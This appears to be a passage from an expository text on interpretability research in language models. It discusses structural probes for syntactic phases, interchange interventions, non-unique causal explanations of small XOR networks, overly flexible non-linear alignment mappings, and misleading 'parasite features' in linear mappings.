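Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a more theoretical kind of structure. In Chomsky's later work, a grammar builds sentences in stages called phases and closes off most of each phase once it is complete. Chen and Chin compared 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
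- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

By their analysis, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the first question, two in the second and three in the third. They measured distances between words with a structural probe, a linear map trained so that distances between the model's internal states match the number of steps between the corresponding words in a grammatical tree. In the intended trees, "him" or "he" is always one step from the following verb, so nothing in the probe's training target should make that distance vary.

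The distance varied in all 13 models, which had between 1 and 27 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. At most layers in every model, the distance was longer in the second question and shorter in the third than in the first. The changes were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. Chen and Chin propose that models represent words as closer together when they belong to the same completed phase. This is an added assumption, since phase theory does not cover distances inside a neural network.

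To rule out differences between the main verbs, they compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The distance was longer in the second question in every model. This control supports the order of the two conditions, but the word "to" alone would predict the same order. The shortening was less robust. In 4 of the 13 models, the typical distance in "expect he ate" was slightly longer than in questions with "see" and similar verbs.

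Their causal test is more informative because it leaves the words of the question unchanged. They replaced the internal state at the main verb with the state from another question, for example putting the state at "think" into a question with "expect". This should move "what" and "him" further apart and bring "him" and "eat" closer together, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, and both predictions for at least one direction of the swap held in 11. If the signs of the effects were random and independent, all four predictions would hold in only one model in 16.

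In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the embedded subject changed in the wrong direction both times. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, inserting "think" moved the subject and verb apart instead of together. Chen and Chin have no general explanation for these exceptions.

The swap also leaves the network with an internal state for "think" when it reads "him to eat", and some of the effect could be a response to this mismatch. Chen and Chin measured changes in the probe's distances, not in the models' answers, and leave open whether the models' behavior depends on the structure they found.

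### Several explanations of one network

A hypothesis can pass every interchange test without being the only one that does. There are at least two ways to compute XOR, the logical operation in the earlier coin models:

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms that always give the same output but have different intermediate variables, and found perfect alignments between the network and both algorithms, 159 in total, not counting those contained in larger ones.

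They also worked in the other direction, first finding circuits, the parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of alignments rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity.

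These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network may do the same calculation twice, in which case both explanations are true. The perfect alignments for two different algorithms are a more serious problem.

Small tasks also provide few tests. Ignoring noise, XOR has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Language models allow far more pairs, but Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

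### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The problem gets worse if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.

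The sum of three numbers shows why this works. If the internal state identifies the question, a mapping can label the state for "3 plus 4 plus 5" with V = 7, even if the network never added 3 and 4. When someone changes V to 8, the mapping can convert the new label into any internal state that makes the network answer 13, so the algorithm is in the mapping. An unrestricted mapping can pass the test by memorization, much as a lookup table can get a perfect ADCE.

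Sutter and colleagues also show that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible non-linear mappings also aligned the algorithm with smaller models, and almost perfectly with models whose weights were still random. These random models had learned nothing about the task, so the close alignment can't be evidence that they use the algorithm.

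In practice, flexible mappings didn't fit every algorithm. In a task that involves comparing pairs of inputs, one implausible algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their mapping.

### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, like the direction in the toy network. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task with names, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear mappings did. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear mappings also means assuming that networks store variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a causal variable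 with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though there were examples in small networks.

Another reply is to require the mapping to work on cases outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear mappings had low accuracy on names that hadn't occurred in training. This is a good reason to prefer tests like those of Boguraev and colleagues, who applied their interventions to new constructions, because memorized pairs of inputs and answers wouldn't transfer to new constructions.

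Linear mappings can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the false grammar rule that verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. Suppose a network's state has two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second makes the next verb plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the states are (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". Replacing the "man" state's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the "woman" state's component gives (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, but only because the direction combines the number that records gender with the unrelated number that controls the verb.

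Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found one for this false rule in Pythia-1b and another for carrying the one in Llama-3.1-8B. In the addition case, the base was 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source was 18 + 11, which doesn't. A successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two learned dimensions lowered the network's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the network barely needed them. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the proposed carry variable, because other components may have compensated for the loss, as in the self-repair experiments.

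Transfer to new cases doesn't rule out parasite features. In the filler-gap experiment, one direction could distinguish sentences that have fillers from those that don't, across every construction, and another could make the sentence more likely to end. A mapping that joined the two would also transfer. The models' predictions depend on the filler, so the models must use it somehow, but not necessarily through the learned direction.

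Sutter and colleagues therefore also examined where ordinary inputs lie in the learned space. For correct subject-verb agreement in number, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the corresponding verb forms. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria, including evidence that the parts left out of an explanation have no effect. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also consider not requiring a unique explanation when the purpose is only to predict or control a model, since several may work equally well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that alignments aren't unique and uses simplified representations to compare circuits.

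### Ambiguous explanations and missing outcomes

Non-uniqueness is a different failure of identification from the one that arises with masked questions. With masked questions, an outcome is missing because nobody can write the question that would produce it. In the XOR network, every swap has an exact, observable outcome, but both algorithms predict all of these outcomes correctly, so the researcher doesn't know which internal states to treat as the intermediate variables.

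Dealing with the missing outcome requires an assumption or a different edit, whereas a further experiment on the network, such as removing a component, may rule out one of the competing explanations. If experiments rule out none of them, more than one may be accurate. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

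Researchers could, in principle, use an internal variable for meaning to obtain the missing outcome. They would run "What is MASK times 20?", replace only the state that represents its meaning with the one from "What is 50 times 20?", and leave the representation of the wording unchanged. But the result would depend on which states the mapping assigned to meaning. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that edits to the meaning change 95% of answers. If the swap changed 30% of answers under one mapping and 10% under another, the direct effect of meaning would be 0.65 under the first and 0.85 under the second.
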